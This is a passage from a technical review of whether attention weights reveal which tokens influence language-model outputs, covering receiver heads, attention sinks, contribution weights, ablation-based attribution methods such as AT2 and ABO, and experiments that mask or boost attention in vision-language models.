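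In plots of one such head per model, the head attends to the beginning of the reasoning when the answer begins, and its attention moves forward through the reasoning as the answer proceeds. This path often ends near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished a solution and started to check it. Sometimes several parallel paths appear, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as alternative solutions that the model follows at once. They chose which heads to plot and covered only a handful of problems, so the plots do not show how common the pattern is.

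Averaging attention over all heads can hide the likely cause of an error. In one example, the smallest model had to simplify an expression to the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The correct result is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model wrote in its reasoning that "C is 0" and lost the last term. When it wrote this, its average attention was mostly on neighbouring words. One middle-layer head, however, gave about five times the average weight to an earlier remark that the $r^3$ term was zero and could be ignored. The model had apparently confused the two terms. This diagnosis is plausible, but it covers only one error and relies on a head selected for attending to reasoning.

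Attention from the marker that ends the reasoning may be more informative than attention to it. *Think Clearly* (2025) compares a failed response with a correct one and finds that the closing marker attends to the passages that contributed to the answer. It attends little to redundant tokens, which tend to come in unbroken runs. *ATTNPO* (2026) looks for a similar distinction in individual heads while the model writes its final answer. Three language models labelled each reasoning step as essential or redundant, and the probe kept only steps on which all three agreed. Such labels are less reliable on hard problems, where exploration that looks redundant can still help the model find the solution.

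### Sentences that later reasoning returns to

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied attention within a model's reasoning. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, to generate one correct and one incorrect response to each of ten mathematics problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

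For each head, the researchers averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then scored each sentence by the mean attention it received from later sentences, leaving out the nearest ones. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few extreme values dominate a distribution.

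Whether a head is a receiver head is fairly stable across problems: heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.45 for randomly selected heads, so much of this overlap isn't specific to receiver heads.

The receiver heads attended most to sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. They attended little to calculations, although these were the largest category, at about a third of all sentences. In one response the model had to count the binary digits of the hexadecimal number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, then decided to convert the number to decimal, and eventually reached the correct answer of 19. The receiver heads attended most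 to the sentences that started a computation or stated a conclusion, which divided the response into recognisable stages.

Receiver heads attend to the same few sentences from many later positions. The heads that Zhang and colleagues describe instead attend to every sentence in turn as the reasoning proceeds, which gives them low kurtosis. In the 14-billion-parameter model, receiver heads were more common in late layers, while the heads that track the reasoning were mostly in the middle layers.

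A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, favoured the same types of sentence, but its receiver heads, unlike the first model's, were not more common in late layers. Receiver heads in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the best-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as those in the base version of Qwen-14B. Llama showed no such difference, so the evidence that training for reasoning creates this concentration comes from one model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) has since used the same scores to find influential sentences in the reasoning of a related 7-billion-parameter model.

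Position affects the scores in two opposite ways. A sentence late in the response competes for attention with more preceding sentences, which lowers its score. But the sentences after it are closer to it on average, which raises its score because attention tends to favour nearby text. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for the two effects to cancel. Leaving out the nearest sentences corrects for only part of the second effect, although they found no sign in exploratory checks that position had produced their results.

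They also tested whether sentences that receive a lot of attention are influential. In one test, they regenerated the response 100 times from a given sentence, with and without that sentence, and measured how later sentences changed. In another, they removed all attention to the sentence. The receiver-head scores correlated only weakly with the two measures (0.22 and 0.19). The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 responses, so the relation seems real, but attention is a poor guide to a particular sentence's influence.

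Switching off heads gave a similarly qualified result. With all its heads active, the model solved 64 per cent of a separate set of 32 problems. It solved 49 per cent without its 256 strongest receiver heads, and 53 per cent without 256 other heads from the same layers. The difference became clear only when 512 of the model's 1,920 heads were switched off. It then solved 28 per cent without the strongest receiver heads and 37 per cent without the other heads.

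### Which steps need distant context

High attention to distant text does not mean that the model needs the text at that step. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Attention*, measured the need more directly by comparing two versions of the same decoding step. In the full version, the model can attend to everything. In the local version, the layers that normally see the whole context can attend only to the first four tokens and the most recent 2,048. If $x$ is the token that actually comes next, the gain from full attention is

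$$g = \log p_{\text{full}}(x) - \log p_{\text{local}}(x).$$

For example, if full attention raises the probability of the right token from 0.3 to 0.6, the gain is 0.69 nats. Feng and colleagues keep the model's own parameters fixed and train only a small added network called the recall head, which is not an attention head. It uses the model's internal state after the local computation to predict whether full attention would help.

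The gain from full attention is concentrated in a few steps. With Qwen3-1.7B on fixed texts, the 10 per cent of positions that the recall head ranked highest accounted for a gain of 0.144 nats per position, averaged over the whole text. Extending the selection to 40 per cent of positions raised this only to 0.150. Full attention made the correct token about four times as likely on average in the top 10 per cent, and about 2 per cent more likely in the next 30 per cent. These figures depend partly on how well the recall head predicts where full attention helps, and a perfect selection would capture more of the gain.

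At each generation step, the recall head determines whether the model repeats the computation with full attention. The table covers five models on two benchmarks, RULER and LongBench. RULER consists of artificial tasks such as finding numbers in a long text, here with 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of context. The LongBench tasks are mostly question answering and summarising.

| Model | RULER score, full | RULER score, local only | RULER score, on demand | Full steps on RULER | Full steps on LongBench |
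|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80 | 27 | 79 | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 33 | 91 | 52% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 94 | 34 | 94 | 42% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96 | 38 | 95 | 32% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 96 | 36 | 96 | 67% | 59% |

Which steps use full attention matters more than how many do. On five RULER tasks with 16,000 tokens of context, Qwen3-1.7B scored 89 when it used full attention at about 41 per cent of steps. It scored 33 when a similar share of steps was chosen at random.

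In one RULER task, the model had to list five variable names from the context. It used full attention at 24 of the answer's 79 steps, including all 16 that produced the names. It mostly used local attention for the surrounding explanation and list formatting. In summaries, it used full attention more often, and this use was less tied to particular words. This agrees with the Fruit-Math result that attention to a source rises when the answer draws on it.

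The percentages of full steps don't measure how many steps need distant context. Feng and colleagues trained the recall heads for Qwen3-1.7B with no penalty for using full attention, so even a tiny expected gain can trigger it. In one summary, the prompt and answer together came to at most 1,830 tokens, which fits inside the local window. Full attention could add nothing there, but the recall head still triggered it at 240 of 391 steps.

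A local step still uses some information from the distant text. The model had processed the whole prompt with full attention before it began to answer, and the recent tokens' keys and values already carried information from further back.

### What observation cannot show

Every study that records only attention weights can miss influence that reaches the current token indirectly. Zhang and colleagues found that the final answer attends little to the question, but it does attend to the reasoning, which the model wrote in response to the question. Information can also pass from the prompt to an intermediate token in an early layer, and from there to the current token in a later layer. The current token then attends to the intermediate token rather than the prompt. A system message can therefore strongly influence the output while receiving little direct attention, and it could lose that influence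 without any change in the direct attention it receives.

Recorded attention also cannot show whether a shift in attention causes a change in behavior or only happens at the same time. Over a conversation, the model attends less to the system message while the context gets longer, the topic moves on and examples of the other speaker's style accumulate. Any of these might by itself make the model less likely to obey the system message. Telling them apart requires changing one while holding the others fixed, which is why Gupta and colleagues followed their measurements with experiments that block attention to a chunk.

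A successful intervention may not confirm the role of the attention that prompted it. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of problems that differ in one detail. In one pair, both problems ask whether a shape has 5 or 6 sides, but the shape is a pentagon in the first and a hexagon in the second. They copied the model's internal state at one word of the reasoning from one problem into the other, which moved the model's preference up to about halfway from one answer to the other. The strongest effects passed from the reasoning to the answer in roughly the same middle layers as the attention heads they had identified. But they replaced the whole residual stream at that word, so the experiment shows that the answer depends on the reasoning, but not which heads carried the information.

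## Whether attention weights show which tokens matter

A prompt token matters to an answer if removing it would change the answer. Researchers test attention weights by ablation, in which they remove tokens and check whether removing those with the largest weights changes the output most. Attention weights agreed weakly with the effects of ablation in the reasoning model that Bogdan and colleagues studied. Other work helps explain why, and finds that attention predicts a token's influence much better once researchers know which heads to rely on.

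Attention averaged over all heads can be almost the same whether or not a model follows an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies how a model responds when told not to say a particular word. Where the pull towards the word was strongest, its mention in the instruction received 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model said it anyway and 1.2 per cent when the model obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent in both cases. These averages were too similar to predict the outcome, though individual heads may still have differed.

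### The dispute over classifiers

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested this on models that mostly sorted texts into categories. Their main results came from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The weights often failed to correlate with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in the input. Shuffling the weights often left the prediction almost unchanged, as did replacing them with a very different set found by search.

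In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first result convincing but not the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. The task also made alternatives easy to find, because many different weightings can produce the same output. In one dataset, the model reduces film reviews averaging 179 tokens to a single number.

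Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran tests on six datasets. On two sets of news articles, a model that weighted every word equally scored within 0.01 of one with learned weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attention contributed almost nothing there, so those datasets could not help answer the question. On the other four, they trained complete models that made the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights, although these weights could not differ as much from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had.

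They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained information about which words were useful. The alternative weights did as well as the original ones on only one of the four datasets, which covered anaemia diagnoses. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation of a prediction, but not necessarily the only one. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by changing the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to matter more, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects of these changes better.

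These results do not settle whether attention weights show which tokens matter in chat models. A classifier makes one decision about a whole text, often between two options, whereas a chat model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and the right choice may depend on one name or number in the prompt. Attention may therefore matter more in generation. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) provides some evidence for this. It shuffled the weights and found that most predictions about single texts stayed correct, but predictions about how two texts relate did not. A prompt and its answer are more like a pair of related texts than a single text.

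However, attention is harder to interpret in models with more layers. The disputed classifiers had one attention layer, but a chat model has dozens, so the position a head attends to may already hold information from other tokens.

### Short values and opposing values

Even within a single head, a token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone.

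Length still leaves out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include all three factors. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector after the output matrix, and $o$ is the output, the token's contribution is

$$c_j = \alpha_j \times \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \times \cos(o, v_j).$$

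The double bars stand for length. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions of all tokens sum to 1, but unlike attention weights they can be negative or greater than 1.

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, with weight 0.8 on the marker that opens the sequence and 0.2 on the word "helicopters". If their value vectors are (−1, 0) and (10, 8), the head's output is 0.8 × (−1, 0) + 0.2 × (10, 8) = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2.

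| Token | Attention weight | Value | Relative length | Cosine with output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.80 | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.24 |
| "helicopters" | 0.20 | (10, 8) | 6.40 | 0.97 | 1.24 |

The marker gets four times as much attention as "helicopters", but the output comes from "helicopters", and the marker slightly reduces it. The lengths of the weighted values, 0.8 for the marker and 2.56 for "helicopters", rank the two tokens correctly but do not show that the marker reduces the output. For a whole layer, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the combined output of all heads as $o$, so the contributions also show how much each head matters.

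The same mismatch occurs in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives 71 per cent of the attention on average but accounts for only 14 per cent of the contribution. Attention weights are more informative for later tokens, where they explain 45 per cent of the variation in contribution. Weight and length together explain 58 per cent, while weight and direction explain 83 per cent.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution reflects importance in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek 7B. They ranked tokens by attention weight, by two versions of the length measure and by contribution. For each ranking, they set the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted a text. If a ranking is good, predictions get much worse when the top tokens are zeroed and only slightly worse when the bottom ones are.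 On school mathematics problems and educational web pages, contribution did best overall and attention weights did worst. Taking direction into account brought the largest improvement.

The test does not quite show what would happen if a user deleted a word from the prompt, because it ranks tokens separately for each head and can set a token's value to zero in one head but not in another. Setting a value to zero also removes exactly the quantity that contribution measures, which gives that measure an advantage over the others.

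The main comparison also leaves out attention sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected the first token, and any token whose value vector pointed in nearly the same direction, from removal. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. They conclude that attention weights wrongly mark sinks as important content. But the test treats tokens as important if removing them does damage, and by that standard the sinks were the most important tokens. Although the attention weights did not show which tokens carry meaning, they did show that the models depend on the sinks.

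The same researchers argue that sinks actively suppress information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the others point slightly towards one another. Attending to the sink can therefore cancel part of what a head takes from other tokens. Suppose values were single numbers, with the sink's at −1 and the average of the others at 4. A head that gave the sink 80 per cent of its attention would output 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, while one that gave it all its attention would output −1, which is further from zero. In the real model, too, the output was smallest when the sink received less than all of the attention.

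One account is that the sink cancels the many small weights that a head spreads over irrelevant tokens, which would otherwise add up. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sink's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions steadily worsened, so the sink is not just a place to put spare attention. But this doesn't prove that its purpose is to suppress noise, because the later layers may have come to depend on a roughly constant vector from the sink. Removing that vector would then do damage whatever its direction.

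### Which layers and heads to rely on

Attention also matters more in some layers than in others. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the internal states of all tokens before the current one with random vectors at a chosen layer. Three 32-layer models answered questions about capital cities as well as usual when the replacement affected only about the top 30 per cent of layers, but did little better than guessing when it affected early layers.

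In another experiment, they asked for the capital of Italy and replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from a different prompt. Doing this in the lower layers changed the answer to "Paris", but in the top third of layers the models still answered "Rome", because the information about Italy had already reached the position that produces the answer. A head in those top layers may still attend to "Italy", but the answer no longer depends on the information it takes from that token.

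The boundary depends on the task and the model. On single-digit arithmetic, a model trained for mathematics still worked with random vectors only in the top 10 per cent of layers, and skipping attention from any layer to the last reduced it to guessing. On questions about a passage, Mistral 7B needed the earlier tokens almost to the last layer, so discarding attention in the top third of a model's layers would be a poor general rule.

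*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses ablations to determine which attention heads to use. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model generated that sentence, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three numbers in the report. Two other heads attended mainly to unrelated words, and attention averaged over all heads was highest at a token with no apparent connection to the sentence.

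Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$. If $A_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to part $i$ of the context, averaged over the tokens of a generated sentence, that part's score is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(i).$$

Suppose one head gives 0.30 to the number "21" and 0.02 to a comma, while another gives 0.02 to the number and 0.50 to the comma. The plain averages are 0.16 for the number and 0.26 for the comma. With coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the number scores 0.272 and the comma 0.068, so the number ranks first.

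To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples. Each ablation hid a random part of the context, half of it on average, from all heads, and they recorded the resulting probability of the original sentence. They then fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these probabilities. This takes about 64,000 forward passes but is done only once for each model.

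The tests of AT2's scores used Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 400 examples from each dataset. One test removed the five highest-scoring parts of the context and measured how much less probable the sentence became. The other compared the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both the plain average and a gradient method. The plain average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 roughly matched methods that need at least 32 ablations for every new example, and it took less than half the time of a single forward pass.

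Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself, so AT2 does not need new training for each kind of question. However, each model needs its own coefficients. The most useful heads were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread throughout Llama 3.1 8B.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to select passages for models to read. On a set of questions whose answers depend on two passages among many, models answered better when given only the passages that AT2 ranked highest. The improvement was larger than when passages were ranked by plain averages.

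AT2 inherits a weakness of ablation because the influence of one part of the context depends on the rest. If two sentences both give the kicker's distances, removing just one may change nothing, even though the model relies on having one of them. Because AT2 adds up separate scores, it can only split the influence between the two sentences and cannot represent that either one is enough.

### A test with a known answer

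Ablation results are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which tokens a model uses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, built prompts in which the relevant tokens are known. They hid the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long unrelated text, asked for the password, and checked that the model answered correctly. A good method should attribute the answer entirely to the system message, the hidden sentence and the question. The hit ratio is the share of the attribution that these parts receive.

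They tested seven methods, including AT2, attention rollout and two based on gradients. TokenSHAP removes tokens in many combinations, and AtMan suppresses attention to a token and measures the effect. They also introduced ABO, which adds an adjustable bias to each token's attention logit and searches for the biases that make the answer most probable. The table gives hit ratios in per cent for some of the methods. "Equal scores" gives every token the same score, to show what a method would achieve with no information.

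| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Even with 1,000 tokens, AT2 gave almost four fifths of its credit to irrelevant text, and ABO gave more than half. In the paper's AT2 example, much of the misplaced credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave similar results.

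Much of the decline with length, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe as a collapse, comes from the way the hit ratio works. A longer prompt contains more irrelevant tokens, and their tiny scores add up. In Mistral 7B, about 72 tokens are relevant whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. AT2 gives the average relevant token 3.3 times the score of the average irrelevant one in the shorter prompt, and 8.2 times in the longer one. The relevant tokens therefore stand out more in the longer prompt, even though their combined share of the score falls from 20 to 6 per cent.

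A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about what remained. With AT2, accuracy was 82.1 per cent with a tenth of the tokens deleted and 81.2 per cent with half deleted. With 90 per cent deleted, accuracy was 56.0 per cent for AT2, 65.1 per cent for ABO and 41.0 per cent for the gradient norm. The scores are therefore good enough to identify text that a model can do without, but not to measure what percentage of an answer came from a given sentence.

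The password task is also unusually simple, because the model only has to copy one word. Its answer key assigns no influence to the surrounding text, which is probably not quite right, since some models use punctuation as attention sinks. The task also covers only the influence of the prompt, but in a longer answer much of the influence comes from text the model has already written.

### Influence through the answer itself

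Ablation, like recorded attention, can miss influence that passes from the prompt through an earlier sentence of the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues test one sentence of an answer, they hide parts of the context but keep the answer's earlier sentences. If one of those sentences already states an intermediate result, hiding the numbers used to calculate it may have little effect on the sentence being tested.

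Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add up the indirect routes as well. They start with any method that scores the direct influence of earlier text on each new token or sentence. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each step sum to 1. If $a_t(p)$ is the direct influence of prompt part $p$ on step $t$, and $a_t(s)$ is that of an earlier step $s$, the total influence of $p$ is

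$$T_t(p) = a_t(p) + \sum_{s<t} a_t(s)\,T_s(p).$$

Suppose a prompt says that Ann has three bags of four apples and then eats two apples. The model takes three steps to work out how many are left. The middle columns of the table show direct influences invented for this example, and the last two show the totals calculated from them.

| Step | Direct: bags | Direct: eats two | Direct: step 1 | Direct: step 2 | Total: bags | Total: eats two |
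|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2. "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 3. "She has 10 left" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The sentence about the bags has no direct influence at the third step, but it still accounts for nearly half of the total (0.1 × 0.9 through the first step plus 0.7 × 0.55 through the second). A method that measures only direct influence on the final sentence would score the sentence about the bags as irrelevant.

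Walker and Ewetz tested the graph on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. They inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Adding the graph to five existing methods improved this count in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most. They also removed sentences in order of their scores, and in every comparison the probability of the original answer fell faster with the graph than without it.

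The gains were smallest for the methods that use gradients. Only one of these methods also uses attention, which it multiplies by gradient scores. With this method, the share of sentences with fair credit rose from 0.52 to 0.62 in the smaller Llama model but hardly changed in the other three models. The graph can only combine measures of direct influence, so it cannot correct poor ones. The highest share for any combination of method and model was only 0.64.

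Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's internal computation. Because the influences on each step must sum to 1, the graph traces every word entirely back to the prompt, even words that the model would have written after almost any prompt. It also cannot represent text that makes a word less likely. If a model writes a word that its instructions forbid, the instructions probably made that word less likely, but the graph would record their direct influence as zero.

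## Blocking or strengthening attention directly

Researchers test whether a model relies on a source by editing its attention during generation and comparing the result with the unedited answer. For example, if a model needs a photograph to name the fruit in it, blocking attention to the photograph as it names the fruit should make the answer worse. Blocking attention to a source usually removes whatever depended on it. Strengthening attention is less predictable. It can more than double a model's accuracy, change nothing, or produce an answer that follows an instruction but leaves out the question.

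### Masking, biasing and multiplying

Masking prevents a head from attending to chosen tokens. The software sets their logits to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero, so the softmax divides all the attention among the remaining tokens. In the earlier example, "humans", "cannot" and "eat" had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Masking "humans" changes them to 0, 0.731 and 0.269. The software could instead set the weight of "humans" to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights unchanged, but the weights would then sum to only 0.335. The difference between the two methods is larger when the masked token had more of the attention.

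A milder edit is to add a constant bias $B$ to a token's logit. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* that this multiplies the logit's exponential by $e^B$, so a bias of 3 multiplies it by about 20. The softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

Researchers can also multiply the finished weights of the chosen tokens by a factor $b$ and divide every weight by the new total. This gives exactly the same result as adding $\log b$ before the softmax. If the chosen tokens start with attention mass $a$, their new mass is

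$$a' = \frac{ba}{1-a+ba}.$$

With $b = 20$, a mass of 0.05 becomes 0.51 and a mass of 0.30 becomes 0.90. The first grows tenfold and the second only threefold because no mass can exceed 1.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) combine blocking and strengthening in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, which uses logic puzzles where each rule has a label such as "Rule14". In selected heads, they mask attention from a label to the text of every other rule and add a bias towards the text of the label's own rule. They report higher accuracy on logic benchmarks for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

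### Hiding part of the context for one step

Gupta and colleagues used blocking to test the peaks they had recorded on the fruit-and-arithmetic task. Their simpler version, lazy blocking, stops only the current token from attending to the image, in every layer and head. Image information can still reach that token through other tokens. Total blocking prevents this by stopping every token after the image from attending to it.

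The wording of the answers varies, so the software hid the image when the last token written was "is", just before the fruit's name. The table gives the percentage of fruits each model named correctly.

| Attention blocked to the image | LLaVA 0.5B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| At the fruit's name, current token only | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
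| At the fruit's name, all later tokens | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| At the words before the name, all later tokens | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking attention to the image did great damage at the fruit's name but none a few words earlier. The models therefore need the image when they name the fruit, not throughout the sentence. Total blocking did more damage than lazy blocking in both 7-billion-parameter models, which shows that some image information reaches the name through other tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, the image comes after the puzzle and the instruction, so only template markers and the first words of the answer can carry this information.

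The smallest model did worse under lazy blocking. It more often denied that there was a fruit or answered with a noun from the puzzle, as in "The fruit in the image is chairs", both of which always count as wrong.

Accuracy stayed above zero partly because models guessed. With the image fully hidden, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for 579 of the 938 photographs, of which 73 showed bananas. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often wrote that there was no image. The Qwen models also sometimes recovered after the block ended, with answers such as "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", which count as correct. The scores therefore understate how much the block removed at the step where it was applied.

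Hiding the instruction at the change of task had an even clearer effect. The share of answers that included a number fell from 83.9 to 0.2 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the published examples, the models named the fruit and stopped. But the experiment did not also hide the instruction earlier, as it did with the image, so it does not show that the instruction matters more at this step than at others.

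Blocking the models' attention to the answer so far at every step made their sentences incoherent. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote loops such as "The fruit in the fruit in the fruit" and named a fruit in only 25.9 per cent of cases. The models clearly depend on their own earlier words, but this does not show that the dependence grows as the answer gets longer.

Some of the smaller changes are probably not effects of blocking. When the researchers blocked attention to the instruction at the change of task, the fruit accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 64.9 to 70.7 per cent, although the model had normally named the fruit before the blocking began. Blocking the image early and blocking the first token of the sequence each produced almost the same rise. A difference in how the researchers generated or scored the runs would explain all three rises, but not drops of 50 or 80 points.

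### Why hiding the first token did no harm

Gupta and colleagues also blocked attention at every step to the first token, the opening marker that acts as an attention sink. Fruit accuracy did not fall, and both models they tested answered the puzzle more often. They conclude that the high attention the marker receives matters little. But removing sinks made models fail in the streaming work and in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's tests.

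The texts differ in length, since answers on the fruit task stop at 25 tokens, but that cannot be the whole explanation because streaming models fail as soon as the sinks disappear. The number of missing tokens may matter more. Streaming software drops several early tokens, whereas here the second token and any later sinks could still take the surplus attention.

How a token is blocked could also matter. Dropping it from the cache removes it before the softmax, so its attention moves to other tokens. If a head gave 90 per cent of its attention to the sink, dropping the sink would increase the other tokens' weights tenfold. Gupta and colleagues describe blocking as setting weights to zero after the softmax, and mention renormalising only for boosting. If their software zeroed the sink's weight without renormalising, the sink's share of attention did not move to other tokens. The head's output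 would then hardly have changed, because sinks tend to have small value vectors.

The tests also measure different things. Scoring every token of a long text would detect predictions that are somewhat worse throughout, but a model with this problem can still name a fruit. The result shows that a model can give a short answer in a fixed format without access to the first token, but it doesn't show that sinks are dispensable.

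### Strengthening attention at the right moment

Gupta and colleagues tested boosting on the task in which a photograph and its caption contradict each other and the model reports an object's location according to each. In all layers and heads, they multiplied attention to the image when the model generated the first word of the location shown in the image, and attention to the caption when it generated the first word of the location given in the caption. For comparison, they boosted attention to the image at every step. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model got both locations right.

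| Model | No boost | Image at every step | Each source at its own step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved the most, which fits its tendency to attend mainly to the caption even when describing the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved little because it already attended to the right source each time.

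These boosts are very strong. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the researchers multiplied the weights by 50. They calculate that this increases an average starting mass of 0.0756 about elevenfold, to 80 per cent of all attention. The true average is probably lower, because the formula applies to each head separately. For example, two heads with masses of 0.001 and 0.15 have about the same starting average, but they would end at 0.05 and 0.90, an average of 0.47.

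Constant boosting hurts because boosts of this size take attention away from the instruction, the caption and the answer so far at every step. The blocking experiments show how much a model relies on some of these. With constant boosting, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on the caption's location fell from 54.1 to 12.9 per cent, and even its accuracy on the image's location fell from 24.3 to 15.1 per cent.

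The comparison does not isolate timing, however, because the timed version boosts two sources and the constant version only one. A run that boosted the image once and never the caption would be more informative. The researchers also supplied knowledge that the model lacked. They knew which source each part of the answer needed because the format was prescribed, which is not the case for ordinary answers.

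*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that chooses which text to emphasise, and how strongly, as a model reasons. It worked better than constantly emphasising the user's question, which also suggests that the emphasised text should change over the course of an answer.

### More attention to function words, little effect

Increasing attention does not always change what a model can do. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a bias of up to 2 to the logits of all these tokens, in every layer and head of four small models. At the strongest setting, attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

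| Model | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No reliable change |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No reliable change |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Both Llama results come from only two random seeds. All four models are base models with under 3.5 billion parameters, and training a model to follow instructions may change how it uses attention. The researchers also checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so attention may have barely shifted at 40 to 90 tokens, where they looked for many of the effects.

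Even the confirmed shift was small. A bias of 2 multiplies the exponentials by 7.4, which would raise an attention mass of 0.50 to 0.88, an increase of 76 per cent. The measured increase was less than a third of that, whereas the boosts on the spatial task were roughly elevenfold.

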